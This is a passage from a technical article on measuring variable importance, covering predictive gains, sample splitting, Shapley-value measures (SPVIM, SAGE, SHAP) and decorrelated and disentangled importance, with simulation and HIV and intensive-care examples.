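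The conditions also depend on the measure. For R-squared, the fit's average squared error only needs to shrink fast enough. For deviance, the predicted probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1, because the penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited. For accuracy and AUC, Williamson and colleagues' conditions involve the fit's largest error, which is harder to control than its average error.

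Accuracy requires the further condition that few people have a risk very close to one half. An error in the estimated risk changes a person's classification only if it moves the estimate across one half. If risks do not cluster there, the number of people affected is at most proportional to the error. The loss for each of them is also at most proportional to the error, because someone with a true risk of 0.51 is almost as likely to be classified correctly either way. The total loss is therefore at most proportional to the squared error, as the argument requires. For AUC, the corresponding condition is that few pairs of people have nearly equal risks.

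### Why the usual interval fails when the gain is zero

Even when the fits converge fast enough, the interval fails if A adds nothing to prediction, which is often the case that interests researchers most. The two oracles then have the same score, and for the measures here they are normally the same function. Each person then has the same influence on the score with A as on the score without it, so these influences cancel in the difference. This removes the leading term of the error, which gives the estimator its normal distribution and standard error, and leaves only the small terms we ignored in deriving the interval.

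An example shows how misleading the interval can be. Suppose there are 10,000 people, A is irrelevant, and Y equals m(L) plus normal noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the fit with A is perfect and the fit without A is off by 0.05. Treating both fits as fixed, the estimated gain is centred on 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. The difference between a person's two squared errors has a standard deviation of only about 0.1, because the two predictions are so similar, so the standard error is 0.001. The bias would usually be harmless, but here it is 2.5 standard errors, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the null hypothesis that A has no importance about 80% of the time. If the fit with A were the inaccurate one instead, the estimate would be centred on -0.0025 and the test would almost never reject.

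More data may not reduce the bias relative to the standard error. If the fitted models have errors of size r, the bias is generally of order r^2 and the standard error of order r/sqrt(n), so their ratio is of order r × sqrt(n). For a correctly specified regression, r shrinks like 1/sqrt(n) and the ratio stays about the same. For flexible algorithms, r shrinks more slowly and the ratio can grow, even when r meets the n^(-1/4) requirement. This is consistent with Williamson and colleagues' warning that the false-positive rate of such a test can be uncontrolled or fall to zero, depending on the algorithms.

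The problem also arises when the true gain is small but not zero. If it were 0.0005 in the same example, the estimate would be centred on 0.003 with a standard error of about 0.001, and most intervals would exclude the true value.

### Scoring the two functions on different people

Williamson and colleagues address this by scoring the function with A on one half of the sample and the function without A on the other half. The two halves contain different people, so their contributions no longer cancel, and the difference between the scores has a normal distribution even if the true gain is zero. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances. This method, called sample splitting, keeps the two groups used for scoring apart from each other, whereas cross-fitting keeps the people used for fitting apart from those used for scoring.

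The two can be combined. With ten folds, the analyst scores the function with A on the odd-numbered folds and the function without A on the even-numbered ones. Each fit can use every fold except the one it is scored on. The test rejects the hypothesis of zero gain if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. This procedure produced the p-values for the HIV sequence features.

In the example with 10,000 people, each function is now scored on 5,000, and the standard error rises from 0.001 to about 0.028. The bias of 0.0025 is less than a tenth of the new standard error, so the false-positive rate is about 6% instead of 80%.

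The cost is a large loss of precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the test would need Delta to be about 0.07, or 7% of the noise variance, despite the 10,000 people. At a gain of that size, the ordinary interval is valid and about five times narrower. Halving the sample would by itself widen an interval by a factor of only 1.4. Most of the loss occurs because the analyst no longer compares two predictions for the same person. In a paired comparison, an unusual outcome makes both predictions look bad and largely cancels out, but with separate halves it affects only one of the scores. (Tests for an association parameter can detect much weaker signals.)

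An analyst who is sure that the gain is positive, perhaps from earlier studies, can avoid this drawback by using the ordinary interval. Without such knowledge, it isn't safe to compute the ordinary interval first and split the data only if the interval is close to zero, because that interval is unreliable when the true gain is near zero.

In large samples, even a trivial gain will be statistically significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also let the analyst choose a threshold, beta, and test whether the gain is larger than beta. The test subtracts beta from the estimated gain before dividing by the standard error. It still needs sample splitting, because the null hypothesis includes a gain of zero. It also requires that the covariates have some predictive value, because if none of them predicts the outcome, even the separate scores can lack the usual normal distribution.

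They describe a more powerful test as an important unresolved need, and suggest averaging the results over many random splits or dividing the data unequally. The bootstrap is simple to use only when the gain is positive. The analyst can then estimate the standard error by rescoring the same two fits on each bootstrap sample, which gave similar intervals in their simulations. When the gain may be zero, the errors of the fits matter, so the analyst would have to refit both functions for every bootstrap sample.

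### How the procedure performs in simulations

Williamson and colleagues tested the estimator on a binary outcome that depended on two independent, normally distributed covariates through a probit model, P(Y=1) = Phi(2.5 X1 + 3.5 X2), where Phi is the standard normal distribution function. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each sample size, with sizes ranging from 100 to 4,000. They estimated the gains in accuracy and AUC with four algorithms: a correctly specified probit regression, a generalized additive model (the sum of a smooth curve for each covariate), a random forest and the Super Learner.

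When both covariates mattered, coverage of the 95% intervals rose towards 95% with sample size for all four algorithms with five-fold cross-fitting. Without cross-fitting, the probit regression and the additive model still did well, but the random forest and the Super Learner did not. Coverage of the random forest's intervals for AUC was then at most 50%, and in some cases it was zero.

A second set of simulations added two irrelevant covariates and used sample splitting. Coverage for an irrelevant covariate was close to 95% at all sample sizes. The test based on accuracy kept its false-positive rate at the intended level with cross-fitting, but rejected too often without it. The standard error needs cross-fitting as well, because pairing a cross-fitted random forest estimate with a standard error computed without cross-fitting made the false-positive rate far too high.

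They also report high power at every sample size, but they measured it only for X2, which raises the best possible accuracy from 0.69 to 0.93, so we can't infer much about power for weak signals. Even with 100 people, a difference that large is about three standard errors. By the same formula, the test would detect a covariate that raised accuracy from 0.92 to 0.93 only about a third of the time with 4,000 people, even if both fits were perfect.

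More demanding simulations had 50, 100 or 200 covariates, of which only X1 and X2 affected the outcome. With 500 observations, the estimates for these two covariates were biased and their confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely. Both problems got worse as the number of covariates grew. With 3,000 observations, performance was similar to that in the simpler simulations. The false-positive rate stayed at the intended level throughout. These results are reassuring for testing but less so for estimation in small studies with many covariates, where the convergence requirement is most doubtful.

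Correlation between covariates worsened the estimator's performance only slightly more, but it changed the quantity being estimated. When X1 had a correlation of 0.7 with an otherwise irrelevant covariate, X3, the true gain for X1 fell from 0.136 to 0.081 in accuracy and from 0.105 to 0.052 in AUC. The gains for X1 and X3 as a group stayed at 0.136 in accuracy and 0.105 in AUC. In the smaller samples, the estimates for groups were more reliable than those for single covariates.

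### Criticism of the original estimator

*Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for R-squared only. *Biometrics* published the paper in 2021 along with a critical response, *Discussion on "Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques"* (Lu and Ishwaran, 2020).

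Their main complaint is that irrelevant variables inflate the estimate. They simulated datasets of 300 and 500 observations and used boosted trees to estimate the importance of a group of covariates. The group started with one useful covariate, gained a second, and then gained three that were pure noise. The estimated importance should have levelled off after the second covariate, but it kept rising, while the permutation importance from a random forest levelled off.

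Lu and Ishwaran's criticism is correct for the estimator they tested, which scores each function on the data used to fit it. Boosted trees can use noise variables to fit the training data more closely, so removing those variables makes the training score worse. The paper also proposed a version that scores the functions on held-out data. Lu and Ishwaran expect this version to do better, but regret that the paper gave no results for it. Williamson and colleagues later ran simulations that support this expectation, and they recommend cross-fitting whenever the analyst uses machine learning.

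Lu and Ishwaran also point out that in the paper's data examples, on house prices in Boston and heart disease in South Africa, every estimate appeared positive and no confidence interval included zero. This might suggest that the method can rank variables but can't identify the useless ones. This objection is harder to dismiss, because cross-fitting alone doesn't make the interval valid when the true importance is zero. The original paper had no valid test for that case, and the later paper used sample splitting to provide one.

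Finally, they note that it may be hard to prove that a machine learning method converges fast enough. They prefer confidence intervals based on subsampling, in which the analyst recomputes the importance on many smaller samples. Subsampling requires only the weaker condition that the estimator, suitably rescaled, has some limiting distribution. It may still fail when the true importance is zero, because Williamson and colleagues say that the estimator then generally has no usable limiting distribution, even after rescaling.

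Lu and Ishwaran comment favourably on how the *Biometrics* paper estimates the function without A. The analyst takes the predictions of the function with A and regresses those on L, rather than regressing Y on L. This is legitimate because m(L) is the average of mu(A,L) among people with the same L. The paper's practical reason was that two separate regressions on the outcome often led to incompatible results. If the first function ignores A, the second regression only has to reproduce its predictions, so the two functions are likely to be similar and the estimated gain close to zero.

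### Targeted learning for a permuted variable

*Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (Wang, Zhou and Hooker, 2024) uses conditional permutation importance to avoid refitting. This method keeps the fitted function that includes A, but replaces each person's A with a random draw from its distribution among people with the same L. Drawing A this way avoids the unrealistic covariate combinations that ordinary permutation creates.

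They say the population value is the same as for methods that refit without the variable. Under squared error it is actually 2 × Delta, for the same reason that shuffling the coin doubled the increase in error. Here the factor of two applies even to variables correlated with the rest, so the ranking is the same.

This estimate does need a bias correction. The function mu(A,L) gives the best predictions for the original data but not for the data with redrawn markers, where the best prediction is m(L). The score on the redrawn data is not at its maximum, so small errors in the fit can change it to first order.

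The usual correction adds the average influence once. Wang and colleagues argue that this can be unstable in small samples and use targeted learning instead, which adjusts the estimated distribution of the data:

1. Fit the prediction function on one part of the sample, and estimate the distributions of A and of Y given L.
2. Calculate the importance and its influence function from these estimates.
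3. Shift the estimated distribution slightly in the direction given by the influence function, choosing the size of the shift that best fits a second part of the sample.
4. Recalculate the importance and its influence function, and repeat until the shifts become negligible.

In large samples this is as efficient as the one-step correction, and Wang and colleagues report that it was more accurate in simulations with limited data, with a similar amount of computation. However, it requires estimating whole conditional distributions, which is often harder than estimating conditional means. It also can't be applied directly to methods that refit the model without A, because it needs a single estimated distribution to update. The difficulty at zero remains, because if A is irrelevant, mu(A,L) equals m(L), redrawing A changes nothing, and the two influence functions cancel as before.

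### Selecting from many variables

A researcher with hundreds of candidate variables usually wants a list of the relevant ones, with a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is irrelevant. The standard way to produce such a list from p-values is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, identify three obstacles to using it with predictive gains.

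One obstacle is computation. Every variable needs its own refit, so 800 variables and five folds require 4,005 fits. Another is that sample splitting reduces power. The least obvious obstacle is that the estimates for irrelevant variables are strongly dependent. For example, the analyst might score the function with all variables on one half of the sample and every reduced function on the other. If the first half happens to contain people who are easy to predict, all the irrelevant variables will appear important at once.

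The method replaces A with a constant, such as its mean, instead of refitting without it. Importance is the resulting increase in the prediction error of the function fitted with all the variables, so five folds need only five fits. To reduce the dependence between the results for different variables, the method draws a new random split of each held-out fold for every variable, so a lucky split for one gives almost no information about the split for another.

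The method estimates the proportion of false discoveries without using p-values. For any threshold t, an irrelevant variable's estimate is about as likely to fall below -t as above t, so the number of estimates below -t indicates how many of those above t are false discoveries. If 40 variables have estimates above t and 4 have estimates below -t, about 10% of the 40 are probably false discoveries. The method chooses the smallest t that keeps this ratio within the limit. Before choosing t, it multiplies each variable's estimate by the prediction error after replacing that variable. This recovers some power because the error tends to be larger when the replaced variable is relevant.

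Wen and colleagues prove that the new method controls the false discovery rate in large samples under certain conditions, and report that its power and error control were competitive with existing methods. One of the main alternatives, Model-X knockoffs, compares each variable with an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other variables but no link to the outcome given the real variables. To construct the copies, the analyst must know or estimate the joint distribution of the covariates. The new method does not require this.

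However, the new measure is no longer the predictive gain. Under squared error, its population value is E[(mu(A,L) - mu(c,L))^2], where c is the constant. Suppose that Y equals A plus noise, A has mean 0 and variance 1, and L is a single normally distributed covariate whose correlation with A is 0.95. The predictive gain is only about 0.10, because L can largely replace A, but the new measure is 1 when c = 0. Wen and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a relevant variable remains detectable when it is highly correlated with others. This helps in finding variables that the best prediction depends on, but not in deciding which measurements a clinic could stop collecting. The new measure also depends on the constant, and in this example it rises from 1 to 2 if c is 1 instead of 0.

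## Sharing the gain among overlapping variables with Shapley values

A variable's predictive gain measures only what the other variables cannot replace, so two identical variables each have a gain of zero even if together they carry all the information about the outcome. An analyst who saw only the two zeros might discard both variables. By contrast, when two variables are useful only in combination, dropping either one removes their entire joint contribution to the prediction, so each gets full credit for that contribution.

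Shapley values avoid both problems by dividing the total performance among the variables in shares that add up to the total. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earn it together. In this setting, the players are variables and the payoff is predictive performance. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define the payoff of a set of variables as the best score that any prediction function can reach using only that set. They call the resulting Shapley value the Shapley population variable importance measure, or SPVIM. Like the predictive gain, it describes the population and does not depend on an algorithm.

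### An average over all orders

Let v(S) be the best achievable score when predictions can use only the variables in the set S, and let p be the number of variables. Now add the variables one at a time and record how much each one raises the score. A variable's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. For variable j, this equals

the sum, over all sets S without j, of (1/p) × [1/C(p-1, |S|)] × [v(S with j) - v(S)],

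where |S| is the number of variables in S, and C(p-1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out j.

The weights are probabilities. Suppose we pick a number from 0 to p-1 at random, then pick that many of the other variables at random. The Shapley value of j is the expected increase in the score when we add j to them. With three variables, we add j to the empty set with probability 1/3, to each of the other variables alone with probability 1/6, and to both of them with probability 1/3.

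Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, describe the Shapley value under squared error as a weighted average of the gains from adding the variable to each possible subset S of the other variables. The predictive gain is the term in which S contains all the other variables. With p variables, this term has weight 1/p, which is less than 3% when p is 37. No term can be negative, so a variable with a positive predictive gain also has a positive Shapley value, but a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if its predictive gain is zero.

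Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, usually called axioms:

- The values add up to the best score with all the variables minus the best score with none.
- Two variables that add the same amount to every set of the others have the same value.
- A variable that adds nothing to any set has a value of zero.
- If the payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each variable's value is the sum of its values for the two. For example, if v is the average R-squared for two outcomes, a variable's value is the average of its values for each outcome.

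The last condition is the least intuitive, but without it the rule would not be unique. For example, splitting the total equally among all the variables that contribute anything would also satisfy the other three. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls this condition "mathematically convenient".

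### Two coins and two correlated variables

Suppose Y is the exclusive-or of two fair coins, which is 1 if exactly one of them lands heads and 0 otherwise. Either coin alone gives no information about Y, so its R-squared is 0, but the two together determine Y exactly. Adding either coin to the other raises R-squared from 0 to 1, so each has a predictive gain of 1, and the gains add up to 2, twice the R-squared of both coins together. The Shapley value of each coin is 0.5, because it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, and each order counts equally.

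With correlated variables, the gains usually add up to too little. Let Y = b1 X1 + b2 X2 + noise, where X1, X2 and the noise are normally distributed with variance 1, the noise is independent of X1 and X2, and X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9. If b1 = b2 = 1, the best prediction from X1 alone is 1.9 X1, since X2 is on average 0.9 X1. The variance of this prediction is 3.61 and that of Y is 4.8, so X1 alone achieves an R-squared of 3.61/4.8, or 0.75. Both variables together achieve 3.8/4.8, or 0.79. The table also shows the case in which only X1 affects the outcome.

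| Case | Variable | R-squared alone | Predictive gain | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 = b2 = 1 | X1 or X2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| b1 = 1, b2 = 0 | X1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| b1 = 1, b2 = 0 | X2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 |

With two variables, the Shapley value is the average of the variable's score alone and its gain. When b1 = b2 = 1, each variable has a gain of only 0.04, which makes both look nearly worthless, but their Shapley values of 0.40 each add up to the full 0.79. When b2 = 0, X2 adds nothing once X1 is known but still has a Shapley value of 0.20, two fifths of the total.

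Gains and Shapley values always rank two variables the same way, but they can rank three differently. Suppose a strong predictor with an R-squared of 0.6 appears twice in the data, next to an unrelated weak predictor that adds 0.1. The weak predictor has the largest gain, 0.1, because each copy of the strong one has a gain of zero. The weak predictor's Shapley value is also 0.1, but each copy's is 0.3.

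Neither number is a good basis for choosing variables here. Keeping the two variables with the highest Shapley values selects both copies of the same variable and gives an R-squared of 0.6, although one copy and the weak predictor would give 0.7. Dropping every variable with a gain of zero leaves only the weak predictor and an R-squared of 0.1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, warns against using Shapley values to select variables, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen.

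Kumar and colleagues point out another difficulty, that adding a copy of one variable changes the values of the others. They discuss explanations of single predictions, but the arithmetic is the same here. If we add a copy of X2 to the data when b1 = b2 = 1, the value of X1 falls from 0.40 to 0.28. X2 and its copy together have a value of 0.51, although they contain no more information than X2 alone. The division of the gain therefore depends on how many versions of a measurement the data include.

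### Estimating the values from data

An exact calculation needs a prediction function for every subset of the variables. With 37 variables, there are about 137 billion subsets. Williamson and Feng avoid this by using the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. They are the numbers that best predict v(S) if we assume that the score of a set is the score with no variables plus the values of its members. The estimator has four steps:

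1. Draw m subsets at random, with the probability of a subset S proportional to 1/C(p-2, |S|-1). The empty and full sets have the same weight as a single variable.
2. For each distinct subset, fit a prediction function that uses only its variables, and estimate the score on held-out data, for example with cross-fitting.
3. Treat the estimated scores as outcomes in a linear regression, with one indicator per variable for whether it belongs to the subset.
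4. Solve the regression under two constraints: the intercept equals the estimated score with no variables, and the coefficients add up to the estimated total improvement. The coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

This regression summarises v without assuming that performance is additive. For the two coins, the best additive summary gives each coin 0.5, which implies that one coin alone has an R-squared of 0.5, although the true value is 0.

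The estimates have error both because the sample contains only n people and because the regression uses only m draws of subsets. In large samples, the variance of an estimated value is approximately a/n + b/m, where a reflects the variation between people and b the variation between subsets. Drawing more subsets reduces only b/m. Williamson and Feng conclude that m needs to grow only in proportion to n, since the error from sampling people soon dominates. This result assumes that the fitted function for every subset approaches its oracle faster than n^(-1/4), the same rate the predictive gain requires of its two functions.

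A Shapley value of zero causes the same difficulty as a gain of zero, so the test again splits the sample. It uses one part to estimate the sum of the variable's Shapley value and the score with no variables, and the other part to estimate the score with no variables on its own.

Williamson and Feng simulated 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes from 500 to 4,000, with 200 covariates. Three covariates affected the outcome and had true values of 0.19, 0.29 and 0.23 on the R-squared scale. Four others were related to the outcome only through their correlation with these three. The one with the strongest correlation, 0.7, had a true value of 0.04, and the others had values of 0.01 or less. The analysis used boosted trees and drew 2n subsets.

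Coverage of the 95% intervals rose to the intended level as the samples grew, and the test kept its false-positive rate for a pure noise variable. Its power was close to 1 for the three direct predictors but low for the four indirect ones, especially in small samples. The results are encouraging because boosted trees may not meet the convergence requirement. However, each tree could make only one split, which suits an outcome that depends on a sum of step functions, as this one did.

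They also analysed 4,000 stays in intensive care, using AUC to measure how well 37 features predict death in hospital. Many of the features were the minimum, average and maximum of the same measurement. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's consciousness, ranked as most important with both boosted trees and neural networks, although its average ranked highest with the trees and its maximum with the networks. The confidence intervals were wide. The two algorithms put roughly 85% of pairs of features in the same order, compared with just under 70% when the analysis used the average size of SHAP values, which explain a fitted model's predictions.

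The analysis fitted models for only 119 distinct subsets, which took two hours per algorithm. This is surprisingly few, because drawing 4,000 subsets of 37 variables with the stated sampling weights would give more than 2,000 distinct ones. The analysis therefore seems to have used far fewer draws than the theory requires, or to have sampled very small and very large subsets more often than the weights imply. If it oversampled those subsets, the estimate for each feature would be closer to an average of its score alone and its predictive gain than to its Shapley value.

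### Population values, SAGE and SHAP

Researchers apply the Shapley formula to at least three payoffs, and the results are easy to confuse. The population measure uses the best score achievable with each subset of variables. SAGE uses the loss of one fitted model, and SHAP uses the model's prediction for one person.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced SAGE, which uses a fitted model f without refitting it. For a subset S of the variables, SAGE averages the model's predictions over the values the other variables might take, given those in S. The payoff of S is how much this averaged prediction reduces the loss compared with predicting the model's mean for everyone. Covert and colleagues distinguish this "model-based" predictive power from the "universal" power of the best possible model. Under squared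 error, the two are equal if f is the conditional mean.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, divides among the variables the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction. Each variable's share can be positive or negative and is in the units of the prediction. SAGE can also work person by person, but it divides each person's loss and then averages the results.

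In the coin example, where heads raises the probability of Y = 1 from 0.6 to 0.9, the coin's population value on the squared-error scale is 0.0225, the same as its gain, because there are no other variables. Suppose an overconfident fitted model predicts 0.5 after tails and 1.0 after heads. The coin's SHAP value is then -0.25 for tails and +0.25 for heads, compared with -0.15 and +0.15 for the best possible model. But its SAGE value is only 0.0125, because the model's predictions are less accurate. Large SHAP values mean that a model's predictions vary strongly with a variable, which may be a fault in the model.

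Williamson and Feng criticise SHAP because, in the intensive care results, it gave very different values to the minimum, average and maximum of the same measurement, although these are highly correlated. This is a good reason not to use SHAP as a substitute for the population measure. But the differences could still correctly describe the fitted models, since one model may rely on the average and another on the maximum.

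SAGE and SHAP also require choosing how to draw values for the missing variables. One option is to draw them from their distribution given the known variables. A variable that the model ignores can then receive credit because it helps predict the variables that the model uses. The other option is to draw the missing variables without regard to the known ones. In the example with b2 = 0, for a model whose prediction is X1, the SAGE value of X2 on the R-squared scale is 0.20 under the first option and zero under the second.

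Kumar and colleagues call this choice a catch-22. Drawing from the conditional distribution requires a model of how all the variables are related. Ignoring the relations is easier, and the SAGE algorithm does this in practice, but it requires evaluating the model at combinations of values that never occur. If X3 is defined as the product of X1 and X2, for instance, almost every such draw violates the definition. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected characteristic for real people but behave differently on the artificial combinations, so the explanations make the models look fair.

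### Credit for a variable that adds nothing

The most serious objection to Shapley values is that they give credit to variables that add nothing once the others are known. When b2 = 0, X2 is useless if X1 is known, yet it receives two fifths of the credit. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a minimal requirement for any importance measure: it should be zero exactly when the variable is independent of the outcome given all the others. Shapley values fail this requirement. In a demonstration with a correlation of 0.6 and 10,000 observations, SAGE assigned clear importance to a variable that did not appear in the formula for the outcome. In theory, that variable's value is 18% of the total. A scientist who read a positive value as a discovery would be wrong, and more data would make the false discovery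 look more certain.

Verdinelli and Wasserman make a related argument with ten identical copies of a variable with variance 1. If the outcome depends on one copy with a coefficient of 1, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.1 on the squared-error scale, so all of them look unimportant. If the outcome depends on the other nine instead, each with a coefficient of 1, the total to divide is 81, and the copy with a coefficient of zero gets 8.1. (Their formula gives 100 here, more than the total.) This example is less convincing than the one with a correlation of 0.9, because with exact copies there is no fact about which of them the outcome depends on. Nine times the supposedly irrelevant copy gives the same prediction.

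They also doubt that the conditions behind the Shapley value suit statistics. They see no reason to care how a variable performs in the smaller models in the average, since most of these predict poorly, and they are not sure that importance should add up when variables interact. They find the value harder to interpret than a predictive gain, since a value of 7.2 has no obvious meaning. This last complaint goes a little too far. The value has a clear, though perhaps not useful, meaning, which is the expected increase in the score when the variable joins a random set of the others.

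The main reply is that a variable that is redundant when the others are measured may be useful when they are not. In the example, X2 alone achieves an R-squared of 0.41, so a clinic without access to X1 would benefit from having it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept this point for correlated predictors in general. They say that someone predicting house prices who is interested in unique contributions may want to discount the number of rooms because it overlaps with floor area, but both are still useful predictors.

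Giving credit to redundant variables can also help in an audit. Kumar and colleagues discuss redlining, in which a lender treats people differently based on their neighbourhood, which stands in for race. A measure that gives race no credit because the model uses only the neighbourhood would miss this. Covert and colleagues likewise say that it may sometimes be desirable to give importance to variables the model does not use.

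The reply works best when the analyst does not know which other variables will be available. Even then, the Shapley weights are a strange description of that uncertainty, because they treat all variables alike. Most clinics know a patient's age and sex, but few have the result of an expensive scan. If the analyst knows what a clinic already measures, the gain from adding a variable to that set answers the question directly. Williamson and Feng suggest that their measure can help decide which measurements to collect, but the value of 0.20 for X2 would mislead a clinic that already records X1.

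Another option, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to Frye and colleagues, is to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If X2 is an effect of X1 and has no other connection to the outcome, X1 always comes first and X2 gets none of the gain. This resolves the ambiguity only as far as the analyst knows the causal order, and the results can depend heavily on how much of that order the analyst specifies.

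### Grouping correlated variables

The simplest alternative is to measure the gain of correlated variables as a group. When b1 = b2 = 1, X1 and X2 have gains of 0.04 each but a joint gain of 0.79. The joint gain does not divide the credit between them. Dividing it is often unnecessary, for example when one blood sample provides both measurements, so a clinic will collect both or neither.

If there are no natural groups, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest building one around the variable of interest. The analyst computes the gain of that variable alone, then adds the variable most correlated with it and computes the gain of the pair, and continues until the group contains every variable. A plot of the gain against group size shows whether a small gain reflects irrelevance or overlap. They tried this on 1,000 observations of ten variables, three of which had pairwise correlations of 0.95. The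 outcome depended on the product of the squares of two of those three. The gain of the first variable alone greatly understated how strongly the outcome depended on it, but the distortion lessened as the group grew.

A group's gain never falls as the group grows, so the plot is easy to read. But the plot can't show which member of the group matters, and a large enough group will include useful variables that have little to do with the original one.

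Shapley values also work for groups of variables, with each group as one player. Williamson and Feng define them for groups that do not overlap and together contain every variable. Grouping reduces the number of subsets and prevents duplicate measurements from reducing the credit given to other variables. In the intensive care data, for example, the minimum, average and maximum of each measurement could form a group. The groups of HIV sequence features overlap, so an analyst would have to redefine them first.

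### Removing the effect of correlation

Verdinelli and Wasserman also consider measures of how strongly the best prediction depends on A, whatever its correlation with L. The easiest one divides the predictive gain by the variation in A that L does not explain:

normalised gain = Delta / E[(A - E(A|L))^2].

In a linear model, the normalised gain equals the squared coefficient of A. For X1 in both Gaussian cases, the gain on the squared-error scale and the unexplained variance are both 0.19, so the normalised gain is 1. The regression coefficient also stays at 1. In nonlinear models, correlation can still affect the normalised gain.

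A more thorough correction, decorrelated importance, is the normalised gain that would result if A and L were independent, with their separate distributions and the function mu(A,L) unchanged. To compute it, one pairs each person's value of A with the covariates of every other person. Correlation between A and L doesn't change the value of this measure, but makes it harder to estimate. If A and L are perfectly correlated, the data contain no information about it, and any valid confidence interval would be infinitely wide. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer such an interval to a Shapley value close to zero because it shows that the importance of A is unknown.

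They call the correction a "Faustian bargain" because it creates new problems. Unlike the estimate of the predictive gain, the new estimate is not protected against small errors in the fitted function. The usual correction for such errors requires estimating probability densities, which is hardest when A and L are strongly correlated, and that is when the measure would be most useful. The measure also depends on mu(A,L) at combinations of A and L that are rare in the data. In one simulation, a covariate was roughly three times the square of A, and the outcome was 5A plus noise. The estimated decorrelated importance was much too low because the fitted function was unreliable at combinations such as a large A with a small covariate.

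Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend the normalised gain as the simplest and most reliable choice, but it can be hard to estimate. With random forests and 20 correlated covariates, their estimates were too low, and the bias increased with the correlation. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely solved this when the true model was linear. The normalised gain also no longer measures the gain in performance. X1 has a value of 1, for example, but a clinic that dropped it would lose only 0.04 in R-squared.

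### Conditional permutation and disentangled importance

Conditional permutation redraws A given L, which avoids impossible combinations of values. Under squared error, its importance score is twice the predictive gain, as Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) also prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance*. It therefore treats correlated variables no more fairly than the gain does, and two identical variables again get zero each.

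One way to generate the draws is to estimate E(A|L) and add the residual of another randomly chosen person. This is valid only if the residuals have the same distribution at every value of L, which is true for jointly normal covariates but not if, for instance, a blood marker varies more among older people.

Du and colleagues propose a different way to share credit, which they call disentangled feature importance:

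1. Transform the covariates into the same number of independent variables, changing them as little as possible.
2. Compute the predictive gain of each independent variable. Without correlation, no information overlaps.
3. Pass each gain back to the original covariates, in proportion to the square of how strongly each covariate varies with that independent variable.

In the Gaussian example, the transformation gives X1 = 0.85 Z1 + 0.53 Z2 and X2 = 0.53 Z1 + 0.85 Z2, where Z1 and Z2 are independent with variance 1. If b1 = 1 and b2 = 0, the gains of Z1 and Z2 are the squares of 0.85 and 0.53, or 0.72 and 0.28. X1 then receives 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 0.60, and X2 receives 2 × 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.40. Dividing by the variance of Y, which is 2, gives 0.30 and 0.20, the same as the Shapley values. The two methods agree for any pair of normally distributed predictors with variance 1 and a linear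 outcome, so an objection to the Shapley value of X2 also applies to its disentangled importance.

The result depends on the transformation. As the correlation approaches 1, the method above gives each of two nearly identical variables half of the signal. But Du and colleagues' example with exact copies uses a transformation in which one independent variable equals the shared variable and the other is pure noise. Each copy then receives the whole signal, and the scores add up to twice the total. They acknowledge this dependence and describe the method as a family of estimands, which an analyst must report together with the chosen settings. They also say that a high score does not mean a variable is indispensable or worth selecting.

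Their simulations used random forests and 2,000 observations, and the outcome was 5 X1 plus noise. When X2 had a correlation of 0.8 with X1, the scores of X1 under disentangled importance, the Shapley value and decorrelated importance were all at least 16, out of a signal variance of 25, but only the first two methods also credited X2. The estimated normalised gain of X1 fell as the correlation rose. Its true value is 25 at any correlation, so the fall was probably due to the bias that Verdinelli and Wasserman found with forests.

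In a second simulation, with cosine functions of both variables, the estimated Shapley values added up to well below the expected total, while the disentangled scores came close to it. True Shapley values always add up to the total, so the shortfall comes from estimation error. Computing the disentangled scores was also much faster than sampling subsets, because it does not require refitting the prediction function for each subset.

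Du and colleagues then applied the method to the 611 HIV pseudoviruses. The highest-scoring groups were sites that vary together with the VRC01 footprint, sugar-attachment sites specific to VRC01, and the footprint itself. Four more groups had smaller but statistically significant scores. By contrast, only the footprint had passed the threshold in Williamson and colleagues' analysis of what each group adds to all the other features.

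The group ranking needs some caution. A group's score is the sum of its members' scores, which cannot be negative, so large groups have an advantage. The data also contain more features (832) than viruses, and Du and colleagues say the transformation is hard to estimate when the sample is small relative to the number of covariates.

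## Estimating an association that keeps its meaning when the model is wrong

Predictive gains and Shapley values do not show the direction of an association. Researchers who want to know its direction and size usually fit a regression and report the coefficient of A. The coefficient is easy to interpret if the regression model is correct, but otherwise it can partly reflect patterns that have nothing to do with A.

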